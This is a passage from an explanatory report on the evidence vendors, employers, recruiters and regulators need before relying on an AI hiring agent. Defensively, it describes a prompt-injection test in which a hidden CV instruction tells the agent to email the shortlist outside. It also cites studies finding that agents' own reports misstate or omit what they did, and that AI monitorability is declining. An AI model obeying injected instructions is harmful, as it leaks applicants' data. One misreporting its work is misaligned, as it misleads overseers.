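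Suppose the vendor wants to release version 3 of the hiring agent for warehouse jobs. The table shows the branch of its safety case that deals with wrongful rejection. Each of the other harms on the vendor's list would need a similar branch.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| **Top claim:** version 3, on its default settings, is acceptably safe for screening English-language applications for warehouse jobs | The claims below, and a branch for each other harm | The list omits a serious harm |
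| **Branch claim:** no more than 4 in 1,000 qualified applicants receive a wrongful rejection | The agent discards at most 2%, and recruiters miss at most 20% of those: 2% × 20% = 0.4% | Agent and recruiters overlook the same people |
| **Sub-claim 1:** the agent discards no more than 2% of qualified applicants | It discarded 12 of 1,000 whom experienced recruiters had judged qualified; upper bound 1.9% | Customers' applicants differ from the sample, or the agent behaves differently in tests |
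| **Sub-claim 2:** recruiters reverse at least 80% of wrong discards during the two-day hold | In pilots, they reversed 172 of 200 that the vendor had planted; lower bound 81% | Recruiters check less carefully after the pilot |
| **Sub-claim 3:** no rejection goes out before the hold ends | Ordinary software outside the model blocks the message, and testers could not get around it | A customer switches off the hold |

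Each of the two bounds has 95% confidence, so the vendor can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

The second sub-claim is the weakest. Recruiters in a pilot have reason to stay alert, because they know someone is checking their work and there are many planted errors to find. At a busy employer, nearly every rejection they review is correct, so they may start approving them all. If they reverse only 30% of wrong discards, 1.4% of qualified applicants are wrongly rejected, three and a half times the limit. Testing the agent on another 10,000 applications would not help, because the uncertainty is about the recruiters. The vendor would do better to run a longer pilot with rarer planted errors, or to improve the agent until the limit can be met even if recruiters reverse fewer wrong discards.

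The vendor will find this easier if it starts the safety case early. Feakins and colleagues criticize AI developers for using safety cases mainly to justify deploying systems they have already built. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the case. They warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company had already decided. They also argue that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development, in reply to critics who want developers to drop safety cases and concentrate on collecting evidence. If the hiring vendor had drafted its case at the design stage, it could have noticed how much depended on the recruiters and, for example, capped the number of rejections each recruiter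 has to review in a day.

A safety case can also convince an executive who does not understand it, especially if an AI system helped write it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. The researchers wrote tests of these abilities for a fictional robotics company that wants to use a coding agent, but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers. The hiring vendor could ask the executive who approves the release what happens to the branch claim if recruiters reverse only 30% of wrong discards.

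### Deciding in advance when to withdraw the agent

After release, the vendor will have customers and revenue to lose, so it should set the conditions for withdrawal beforehand. For example, it could have experts re-read 1,000 qualified applications a month and suspend the agent if it discarded 30 or more of them. An agent at the 2% limit would trigger a suspension about one month in 50. An agent that had slipped to 3% would trigger one in only about half of months, so it could easily stay in service for another month or two. A lower threshold would catch the decline sooner but cause more false alarms.

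Barrett and colleagues examine similar timing problems in their robotics example. Time passes between detecting a problem and responding to it, the agent's capabilities may grow while the safety case is still in force, and some of its code may already be in products that customers own. The hiring vendor faces the same difficulty with rejections that have already gone out. Suspending the agent does not reverse them, so the vendor needs records of which version handled each application if it wants employers to reconsider those applicants.

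Monthly sampling is too slow for some harms, such as sending medical details to the wrong person. For these, developers use monitors that check an agent's actions, and often its written reasoning, and can stop it before it does damage. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, from tests of models before their release, that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are declining. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected. A safety case that depends on a monitor may therefore fail when the vendor moves to a newer model, even if that model makes fewer mistakes. Limits on what the agent can do, such as the block on early rejections, do not depend on a monitor.

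### Why a customer cannot simply adopt the developer's evidence

The vendor's safety case covers one version of the agent, on default settings, for warehouse jobs. An employer may switch off the hold to fill posts faster, which raises the limit on wrongful rejections from 0.4% to 2%. An employer that uses the agent to hire nurses can learn little about its error rate from the 1,000 test applications. And connecting the agent to the employer's email archive creates a hazard the vendor had no reason to test.

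The vendor may have the same problem with its own supplier. If it bought the model from another company, that company tested the model without the vendor's instructions and tools. Forecasts based on real use also have this limit. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent and traffic from other companies' software from their main forecasts. The last group would include a hiring agent built on the same model.

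Developers publish some of their results in *system cards*, which are reports on how they tested a model or product. Barrett and colleagues argue that customers also need component safety cases, which are arguments about the model or agent that customers can build into a safety case for their own use of it. They say that frontier developers do not currently provide these. A component case for the hiring agent would have to state the conditions it relies on, including the two-day hold and recruiters who reverse four out of five wrong discards. The employer could then check whether its own recruiters reverse that many.

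## Evidence an organization needs before deploying an agent

The employer that buys the hiring agent decides which jobs the agent handles, which systems it can reach and who checks its work, but can't retrain the agent's model or repair its file reader. Some of the employer's choices, such as switching off the two-day hold, would undermine the vendor's safety case.

The employer may also have to pay for the agent's mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had said that a passenger could claim a bereavement discount after flying, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada denied that it was liable for the chatbot's information. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was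 accurate, and awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a rejected job applicant would have to bring a different kind of claim. Still, an employer with records of its tests is better placed to argue that it took care.

### Defining the job and the permissions

The employer can gather its evidence in seven steps, leaving those that affect real applicants until late.

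| Step | What the employer learns that a vendor's score cannot show |
|---|---|
| Define the task and permissions | Which errors are possible in this deployment |
| Test on its own cases | How often the agent fails on this employer's jobs and applicants |
| Repeat the runs | Whether the same applicant would get the same result again |
| Attack the configured system | What an outsider could do with the access this employer has granted |
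| Run the agent beside human staff | Whether it improves on the recruiters, and what they do with its output |
| Release it in stages | Whether the results hold up at full volume |
| Fix conditions for stopping | How quickly the employer could notice a decline and act on it |

An agent should have only the permissions its task requires. An agent that schedules interviews needs access to calendars, but not to the company's email archive. In *AI Agents* (2026), the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore drew lessons from a four-month trial that Singapore's government ran with Google. It suggests that higher-risk actions may need approval in advance, while staff can review lower-risk ones afterwards if the outcome is reversible and people have a means of redress. On this basis, an employer could let the agent book interviews freely, because a recruiter can rebook them, but require approval before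 every rejection.

Defining the task also means deciding what counts as a correct result, which takes longer than buyers may expect. Rumman Chowdhury, whose company Humane Intelligence evaluates AI systems, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that she has to help clients define "good" every time. If two recruiters disagree about 10 applications in 100, the employer can't use either one's judgments to show that the agent makes fewer than 4 errors in 1,000. The employer first has to settle the disputed cases, or replace vague requirements such as "relevant experience" with ones that recruiters apply the same way.

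### Work-based tests and the employer's own cases

Some public tests are closer than exam-style benchmarks to the work an employer would assign an agent. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% that October. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

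The index adds a comparison with a human standard and tests agents on whole jobs. This matters because an agent can answer every question about a project correctly and still deliver work that no client would accept. By the break-even rule, an agent that succeeds 41.3% of the time is worth using if a failed attempt costs less than about 70% of what a success saves. A design job may well meet that condition if the client can judge the result at a glance.

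The figure is much less informative for the hiring employer. It averages over kinds of work the employer doesn't need, and it treats a project that falls slightly short the same as a useless one. A freelance client can also inspect the finished product, but a hiring agent makes thousands of small decisions, and nobody may ever look at the bad ones. The test also didn't include this employer's software, rules or permissions.

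Organizations that test their own applications also seem to find public benchmarks of limited use. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot in Singapore that paired 17 organizations deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check for unsafe content in applications that outsiders use. They most often used test cases specific to the application, though according to the report, nobody has the right dataset ready.

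An employer can test a hiring agent on last year's applications, but its past decisions are a poor standard for judging the agent's choices. If recruiters used to overlook career changers, an agent that also overlooks them would score well. Experienced recruiters should instead re-read a sample of the applications, including those from rejected applicants, without seeing the original decisions. The sample also needs enough applications from smaller groups.

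The pilot's report recommends checking the steps between input and output as well, and describes this as essential for agents. An employer could compare the text the agent extracted from each CV with the original file. If the agent lost the second page of a CV but happened to reject the applicant for a valid reason, checking only the final decision would miss the fault.

### Running the same case more than once

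An average success rate doesn't show how reliable an agent is from one run to the next. Suppose an agent handles each vacancy correctly 90% of the time. If the runs are independent, the chance that it handles the same vacancy correctly eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Another agent could also average 90% by always failing on one vacancy in ten, perhaps those that require a foreign licence, and always succeeding on the rest. It would handle nine vacancies in ten correctly all eight times. The employer could send the foreign-licence vacancies to a recruiter, but there is no such simple remedy for random errors.

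*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On single tries, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. The researchers then estimated how often a model would get a whole group right, with four runs of each of the four questions. The same five models averaged 86%.

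Claude Opus 5.5 was only 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on whole groups. The ranking can also depend on the test. Fable 5.2 did about twice as well as GPT-6 Astra on freelance projects, but it got 74% of the groups right, while GPT-6 Astra got 83%.

Rewording a question revealed more than repeating it. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single tries right. If every try had the same independent chance of success, the model would have answered a question correctly four times in a row 91.5% of the time. It actually did so 97.5% of the time, because its errors fell mostly on the same few questions. By contrast, a model that failed one variant of a question was only a little more likely to fail the others. Among the best 12 models, most groups of variants with any failure had just one.

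An employer that runs each CV through an agent five times could get the same result every time and still miss how much that result depends on the way the CV is written. It should also test versions with the sections in another order, a different layout or a different name. Running the same CV repeatedly is still worthwhile, since Privacy International's ten identical CVs received different scores.

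These percentages don't apply directly to hiring. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so their test overstates how often models fail at everyday tasks. They also gave the models no tools and only one turn. Their breakdown of errors, which attributes 73% of wrong answers to misread images, is more useful to an employer. If warehouse applicants submit photographs of their forklift licences, the employer needs to include such photographs in its test.

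### Attacking the configured system

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post, security executive Ori Segal called the hijacking the only new part of the attack and argued that the other steps needed no AI.

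A vendor's test could not have shown how dangerous the tool was inside Binance, because that depended on what the company had connected it to. The hiring agent has a similar weakness because its work is mostly opening files from strangers. Those files can contain hidden instructions, which stood out among the cybersecurity risks in the Singapore trial.

The employer can list every route by which outsiders' text reaches the agent, such as CVs, online profiles, email replies and calendar invitations, and every action the agent can take. Testers then try to trigger each harmful action through each route. For example, they might hide an instruction in a CV to send the shortlist to an outside address. They should test a copy of the real configuration with invented applicants. A vendor's SOC 2 report on its security controls, or a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, doesn't replace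 this test, because the employer chose what the agent connects to.

When an attack succeeds, the employer can often remove a permission more easily than it can make the model resist. If the mail system lets the agent write only to the applicant whose file is open, an attacker can't get the agent to email the shortlist to anyone else. The employer should repeat the attack after making the change, and again whenever someone connects a new system.

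### Working beside recruiters

When the employer tries the agent alongside its recruiters, it learns most from the applicants whom only one of them selected, and little from those on whom they agree. The employer can interview a random sample of applicants selected only by the agent and of those selected only by the recruiters, plus a few whom both rejected, without telling the interviewers who selected whom.

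*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka and Palikot, 2025) reports two field experiments in which candidates were shortlisted either with the help of AI-led interviews or from CVs alone, then took a blind final interview. Candidates shortlisted with AI help passed more often, by 17.5 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in the other. The margins of error were about 17 and 23 points, so the larger gain could be due to chance.

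In the same experiments, three quarters of the candidates invited to an AI interview never completed it. Those who completed it seem to have been more motivated to find a job, which is different from being likely to interview well. An employer that judged the trial only by its shortlist would not notice the good candidates who gave up.

A much larger trial, by Jabarian and Henkel, had better results for applicants. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that it randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. The AI interviews led to more job offers, more job starts and better short-term retention. The trial took place at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that, according to Chicago Booth, hires for healthcare, IT and industrial jobs. Human recruiters evaluated the interviews and decided whom to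 hire, so the trial is good evidence for using an AI interviewer under that arrangement, but it didn't test an agent that rejects applicants by itself.

### More output or better results

An agent can perform its task well and still be worth little to the organization. Software companies have the best data on this, because they record every change to their code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had ordered it to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes to a program) per engineer. The company hit the target in the tenth month, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise.

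The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated review came to cover more changes than human review did, and the people who still reviewed changes increasingly approved them without comment. The rate at which changes were reversed stayed steady, which is somewhat reassuring, but people reverse only the faults they notice. He and colleagues call pull requests a proxy for productivity, and because developers chose when to start using AI, they can't say exactly how large its effect was.

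Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, that the gains from AI tools shrink as the work gets closer to users. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that the tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but increased the number of projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that people still have to carry out. They also found moderately more new apps in four marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

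Interviews could be the bottleneck in hiring. Suppose the agent saves five minutes on each of 5,000 applications a month, or about 417 hours. If it also sends 200 more people to one-hour interviews with two members of staff, those interviews take up 400 of the hours saved. The trial should therefore measure the result the employer wanted, such as the cost of each new employee who is still there after six months, rather than the number of profiles screened or messages sent, which will go up whether or not hiring improves.

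### Release in stages, with conditions for stopping

After the trial, the employer can widen the agent's authority in stages. It might start with a few vacancies and let the agent rank applicants, then schedule interviews, and finally send rejections after the two-day hold. Throughout, recruiters should keep handling a random share of vacancies without the agent. If a change in the local job market means fewer good people apply, results will fall in both groups, so the employer won't blame the agent.

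Before each stage, the employer needs to decide what would send the agent back to the previous one. For example, it could plant a few wrong rejections among the real ones every week and narrow the agent's authority if recruiters reverse fewer than 80% of the planted ones, the rate the vendor's safety case depends on. The employer might stop the agent altogether after a single message containing another applicant's medical details. If the vendor changes the model, the employer should rerun its saved test cases before the agent handles real applications.

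Somebody must have the authority to stop the agent, even on a busy day, and the employer must be able to manage without it. An employer that has cut its recruiting staff by half may keep a faulty agent running because too few people are left to do the work.

### Why few deployers buy outside assurance

An organization could pay a specialist to do much of this, but few do. In *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, Pratt reports low demand for outside assurance, and assurers told him that clients request monitoring after deployment less than any other service. He attributes the low demand to unclear regulatory expectations, limited awareness of what assurers offer, limited knowledge of the risks and fear of exposing proprietary systems. Pratt works for Partnership on AI, a coalition that promotes assurance. The coalition's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*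 traces demand to regulation, liability and market expectations, so an organization that faces none of these has little reason to pay.

Deployers who want help with testing have trouble choosing a tester. In Singapore's pilot, most deployers were interested in accuracy and robustness, compliance with the rules for their use, and content safety. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants wanted cheaper tools, accreditation for testers, and standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients can't tell which firms are able to do the work. He also said that if a company hasn't built a way to test its agent repeatedly, an outside auditor can do little more than attack the agent or test its parts one at a time.

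Cost is another obstacle. Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer of the Mount Sinai hospital group, says in Fathom's *The Missing Layer* that using outside auditors for every use of AI would be unworkable, but that using them for high-risk decisions becomes almost standard. Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* points out that large organizations can afford tailored evaluations and smaller ones usually can't. Resaro sells assurance, and many others quoted on this subject have a similar interest. At Pratt's workshop, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation as a promising way to raise demand, but they were attending an event about assurance.

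Singapore's programme shows that deployers will take part in testing when someone organizes it. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications, including a hiring agent, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That month the government announced an accreditation scheme for testers. It is less clear whether deployers would pay the full price, because some testers may have worked for free and the foundation was planning to cover part of the fees.

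An employer with a limited budget might hire outsiders for the attack tests, which need skills that recruiters lack, and run the trial on its own applications in-house. It can also ask the vendor to underwrite the risk, which costs nothing to ask. Dave Garland, who invests in property technology, told Fathom that he asks vendors whether they would do this if their system is as good as they claim. A vendor might refuse because no insurer will cover it, so a refusal is weak evidence about the agent. But the employer learns from it who will pay for a wrongful rejection, and therefore which loss to use when working out how much testing it needs.

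## Evidence a user needs while working with an agent

The employer's trial shows how often the hiring agent is right on average. The recruiter has to decide whether to accept today's shortlist or send the draft on the screen, and can't tell from that average whether either one is good.

Suppose the agent drafts 100 messages a week. Of these, 80 are routine interview invitations, of which 78 are good, and 20 answer applicants' questions, of which only 11 are good. Under the break-even rule, the recruiter should send drafts unchecked if more than 75% are good, so they can send the invitations unchecked but should check the answers. Sending the answers unchecked would save 55 minutes on the good ones and lose 135 on the bad ones. A recruiter who knew only that 89% of all the drafts were good would apply the rule to the whole batch and send the answers unchecked too.

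A score for the AI alone can also be a poor guide to what people achieve with it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people use AI advice, including a randomized trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. By themselves, the AI models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their ordinary resources. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, but people using newer ones can still leave out a symptom or misread the answer.

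### Measuring calibrated reliance

Calibrated reliance means relying on an agent when it is right and checking or overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting or redoing correct output. To measure them, an employer needs cases with known answers. Suppose it records how a recruiter responds to 100 of the agent's recommendations, which experienced colleagues have already judged:

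| | Recruiter accepts | Recruiter rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Agent wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The over-reliance rate is 12/20, or 60%, and the under-reliance rate is 4/80, or 5%. The recruiter responded correctly 84 times but would have been correct 80 times by accepting everything, so the review added little.

Both rates are necessary. Suppose a warning makes the recruiter more suspicious, and they now accept 56 of the 80 correct recommendations and 7 of the 20 wrong ones. Over-reliance falls to 35%, but under-reliance rises to 30%. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong recommendations is still 35 percentage points, so the recruiter has become more cautious without getting better at spotting errors. They accept 5 fewer wrong recommendations but reject 20 more correct ones, so the warning is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation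 does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) defines the terms more broadly, by comparing the AI with the person. Under this definition, a recruiter also under-relies when they overrule an imperfect agent that would have chosen better than they did.

The table covers only the output that the recruiter sees. If the agent leaves a qualified applicant off the shortlist, the recruiter has nothing to accept or reject, so the test should also include discarded applications. Counting clicks can't replace known answers. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a coding agent with planted defects, points out that a user may think hard while doing little on screen, or be busy on screen while checking only superficially.

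### Warnings, confidence and sources

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that warnings and labels are unlikely to be enough on their own. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which many experiments treat as one. A recruiter may doubt a candidate's score, open the CV, miss the mistake and accept the score anyway. A general warning can make the recruiter doubt the score but doesn't help them check it.

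In one randomized trial that they describe, medical students used ChatGPT for diagnosis, and some saw the standard notice that it can make mistakes. The notice did not significantly change how often the students took ChatGPT's advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson tested a permanent disclaimer with 400 people, who solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images with AI advice. The disclaimer reduced over-reliance in some conditions but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad, much like the warning in the example above.

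Specific warnings look more promising than general ones. Cabrera, Perer and Hong ran experiments in three fields and found that people caught more errors when they had a description of where the AI tended to fail. For example, a recruiter who knows that an agent often misreads scanned CVs, and not just that it may make mistakes, can tell which files to open.

A **confidence statement** could do the same for individual outputs if it tracks accuracy. If an agent is "90% sure" of each of 100 recommendations, about 90 should be correct. Bo and colleagues also highlighted the words the model was least certain about, with the same mixed results as the disclaimer. Steyvers and colleagues had more success when they matched the confidence expressed in a model's explanations to its internal confidence, and their participants became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

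**Sources** help because they make checking easier. In a large controlled experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on incorrect answers when those answers came with sources. Explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. A link to the line of a candidate's CV that shows the required licence may therefore be better than a fluent paragraph on why the candidate suits the job.

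### Plans shown in advance

Some agents show a plan before they act, which lets the user stop a mistake early. A study by He, Demartini and Gadiraju tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill, in a simulated environment. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions step by step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the initial plans were correct and three were flawed.

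Based on the published averages, participants who could not edit the plans trusted correct and flawed plans at the same rate, 87%. By this measure, seeing the plan did not help them tell the two apart. One flawed plan still led to the right result about three quarters of the time, so trusting it was less of a mistake than the scoring implies. But another combined two currency transactions in a single step, which made the agent miss one of them. That plan never worked unedited, yet about 84% of these participants trusted it.

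Editing improved that plan a little and made all three correct plans worse on average. Participants who took part in both planning and execution got the right result 56% of the time, compared with 54% for those who took part in neither, and they reported a heavier mental load. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very weak model by today's standards. A current agent would make fewer bad plans, but users might not find the remaining ones any easier to spot.

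### Approval prompts

An approval prompt asks the user to allow a specific action, such as deleting a file or sending a rejection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

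Anthropic was arguing for a product change, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Still, a similar decline would undermine the vendor's safety case for the hiring agent, which assumes that recruiters reverse 80% of wrong rejections. An employer can test for this decline by planting wrong rejections at the start of a long session and again late in it.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove over-reliance, because most commands are harmless. They reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they seem to give plans more thought. But a user may reject a sound plan because they want something else, and the experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggests that users can pay attention to a plan and still miss its flaws.

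Experienced users rely less on approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That may be right, but the figures don't show how many errors either group missed, so nobody can calculate an over-reliance rate from them.

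The agent can also stop and ask the user a question. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, though Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. A question such as "Does experience in the army count?" helps the recruiter because it shows them a decision that the agent would otherwise make alone.

### Action logs and trust labels

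Users can also consult the agent's action log, but reading it takes time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with a web-browsing agent. In the first, participants found the log long and repetitive, and they and the agent together often got the wrong result. When they worked out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 completed attempts were wrong. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

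The researchers then compared three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process, and the most with a summary that set out the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. A recruiter could make the same mistake after reading that the agent "compared each CV with the job description", which doesn't show whether it compared them correctly.

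In the last study, a new interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than with the old interface. The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence is a reason to measure how many errors users catch as well as how satisfied they are.

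A **trust label** indicates that someone has examined the system and found it trustworthy. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. Labels increased trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. But the survey measured attitudes, not whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. A label that makes a recruiter accept more of an AI's recommendations, right or wrong, reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. Blanchard and colleagues warn that presenting a tool as vetted can lead users to treat its output as already checked.

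### The agent's own report

Users often skip the log and read the agent's report of what it did instead. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions. The share was about the same in sessions that later needed human correction, so users could not judge from a report's completeness whether the work had gone well.

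A summary has to leave out details that users don't want, such as a list of every file the agent opened. More worryingly, reports moved closer to the agent's original plan as its actions departed from it, although in general they did not resemble the plan more than the actions. They were therefore most likely to mislead when the agent had changed course, which is when the user most needs to know what happened. The hiring agent might plan to read 140 applications, fail to open 18, and report that it "reviewed the applications and selected the ten strongest". The recruiter can check this by comparing the number of files in the log with the number of applicants.

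Agents can also misreport their progress. Tang and colleagues, cited by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, analyzed 20,574 real coding sessions and identified seven recurring kinds of misalignment between developers and agents, one of which concerned how agents report progress. Across all seven kinds, most episodes took extra effort from developers and reduced their trust rather than causing damage, but most of the visible fixes required the developer to correct the agent explicitly.

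Having another model check the report may not solve the problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to decide whether the logs supported claims that simple rules could not match. They then reviewed 99 of its verdicts by hand and found 63 claims unsupported, 37 of which the model had accepted. They discarded that measure. Reports that all tests passed need similar care, because the tests may not cover what the user asked for. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that coding tools show what passing checks establish and highlight untested requirements.

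### The cost of checking

If cues and reports are unreliable, the user can check the work directly, but this may take as long as doing the work themselves. Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that this is often true in legal practice. Lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court, and courts in Australia and elsewhere have reprimanded some for filing inaccurate AI output. The more work lawyers give to AI, the more they have to check by hand, which often leaves little net benefit.

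Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's reply, objects that the argument lacks new empirical evidence and that firms adopt AI for gains on parts of their files. Both positions can be right, because some parts are much easier to check than others.

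*From Process to Evidence* explains that a lawyer can look up a citation to see whether the case exists, but must repeat the research to find out whether the AI missed an important case. The lawyer could split the task and use AI only for the parts where they can check its output and know how often it fails, but lawyers rarely have those failure rates. The American Bar Association allows less checking when earlier tests give a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. A lawyer without such tests must check everything or accept an unknown risk.

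A firm could run the tests itself, but they may take most of the time it would save by not checking the AI's work. Suppose it has AI summarize 1,000 leases. Comparing a summary with its lease takes 10 minutes and reveals any error, while an error that slips through creates 40 hours of work on average. Checking every summary therefore saves time overall if more than 1 in 240 is wrong. By the rule of three, the firm would have to check about 720 summaries and find no errors to show that the rate is lower. That would take 120 of the 167 hours needed to check all 1,000.

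If a check costs c and an uncaught error costs L, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above c/L. Showing that the rate is below c/L takes about 3L/c checks, so the test costs about three times the loss from one error, whatever each check costs. A firm with 20,000 similar leases could easily justify that expense, but a small firm could not.

Penalties give lawyers a reason to check even without good error rates. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because sanctions and malpractice claims make failing to check more expensive. But penalties don't make every lawyer check. *From Process to Evidence* cites a database with more than 2,293 incidents of AI fabrications in legal proceedings, and describes a lawyer who filed invented material even though the firm's written policy required independent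 checks.

People without a lawyer are in a weaker position because they may not know how to check what an AI tells them. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 accounts, posted on Reddit, of people using AI for legal problems. A minority compared several models or asked other Reddit users before acting. Most accounts did not mention any checking, though some of these people may have checked without saying so. Agreement between models is weak evidence, because they can make the same mistake.

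One remedy is to share the cost of testing. *From Process to Evidence* calls for lists of legal tasks broken down by how AI fails at them, regularly updated public benchmarks, and software that lets organizations run standard tests on their confidential documents. If 20 firms shared the lease test, each would pay for 6 hours of checking instead of 120, although someone would have to repeat the test when the tool changed. For over a decade, courts have accepted software that finds relevant documents in lawsuits on the basis of this kind of measurement. That software's performance is easier to measure because the set of documents is fixed and people can label a sample.

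Another remedy is to make each check less work. *GANDR* (2026) presents a system in which two AI agents produce a legal answer and check whether the sources support each claim. On 185 test items, it outperformed every other system built on the same model. But automatic checks can also create work. In a test by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, the tool that caught the most citation errors found 83% of them, but more than half of the citations it flagged were correct.

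The hiring vendor could similarly have the agent name the requirement a rejected applicant fails to meet and link to the relevant part of the CV. The recruiter could then check many rejections in seconds. But if the agent rejects an applicant for having no forklift licence, there may be no line to link to, and the recruiter would have to read the whole CV to make sure the agent didn't miss one.

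## Evidence a regulator needs before allowing an agent

An employment regulator deciding whether to allow hiring agents needs written evidence that outsiders can check, from tests that different vendors ran in the same way. A recruiter who accepts one wrong rejection harms one applicant, but the regulator's decision affects every employer that uses an agent. The regulator may also have to defend that decision in court, and vendors will demand reasons if it bans their product or treats them differently from a competitor.

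A regulator also has to count harms that neither the vendor nor the employer bears. Suppose each recruiter wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants, while the agent wrongly rejects only 2%. If recruiters' mistakes are unrelated, a qualified person who applies to ten employers will almost certainly get past at least one recruiter. But if all ten employers use the agent and it misreads the same CVs every time, all ten will reject the same 2% of qualified applicants. Real recruiters share some prejudices, so the difference is smaller in practice. Still, each employer's own trial would show fewer wrongful rejections, and someone would have to compare rejections across employers to find the people the agent rejects everywhere.

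### The validity case

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes that institutions write a *validity case* before relying on an AI system's conclusions about people. A validity case is an argument that an output means what the institution takes it to mean and that this meaning justifies the decision, whereas a safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe.

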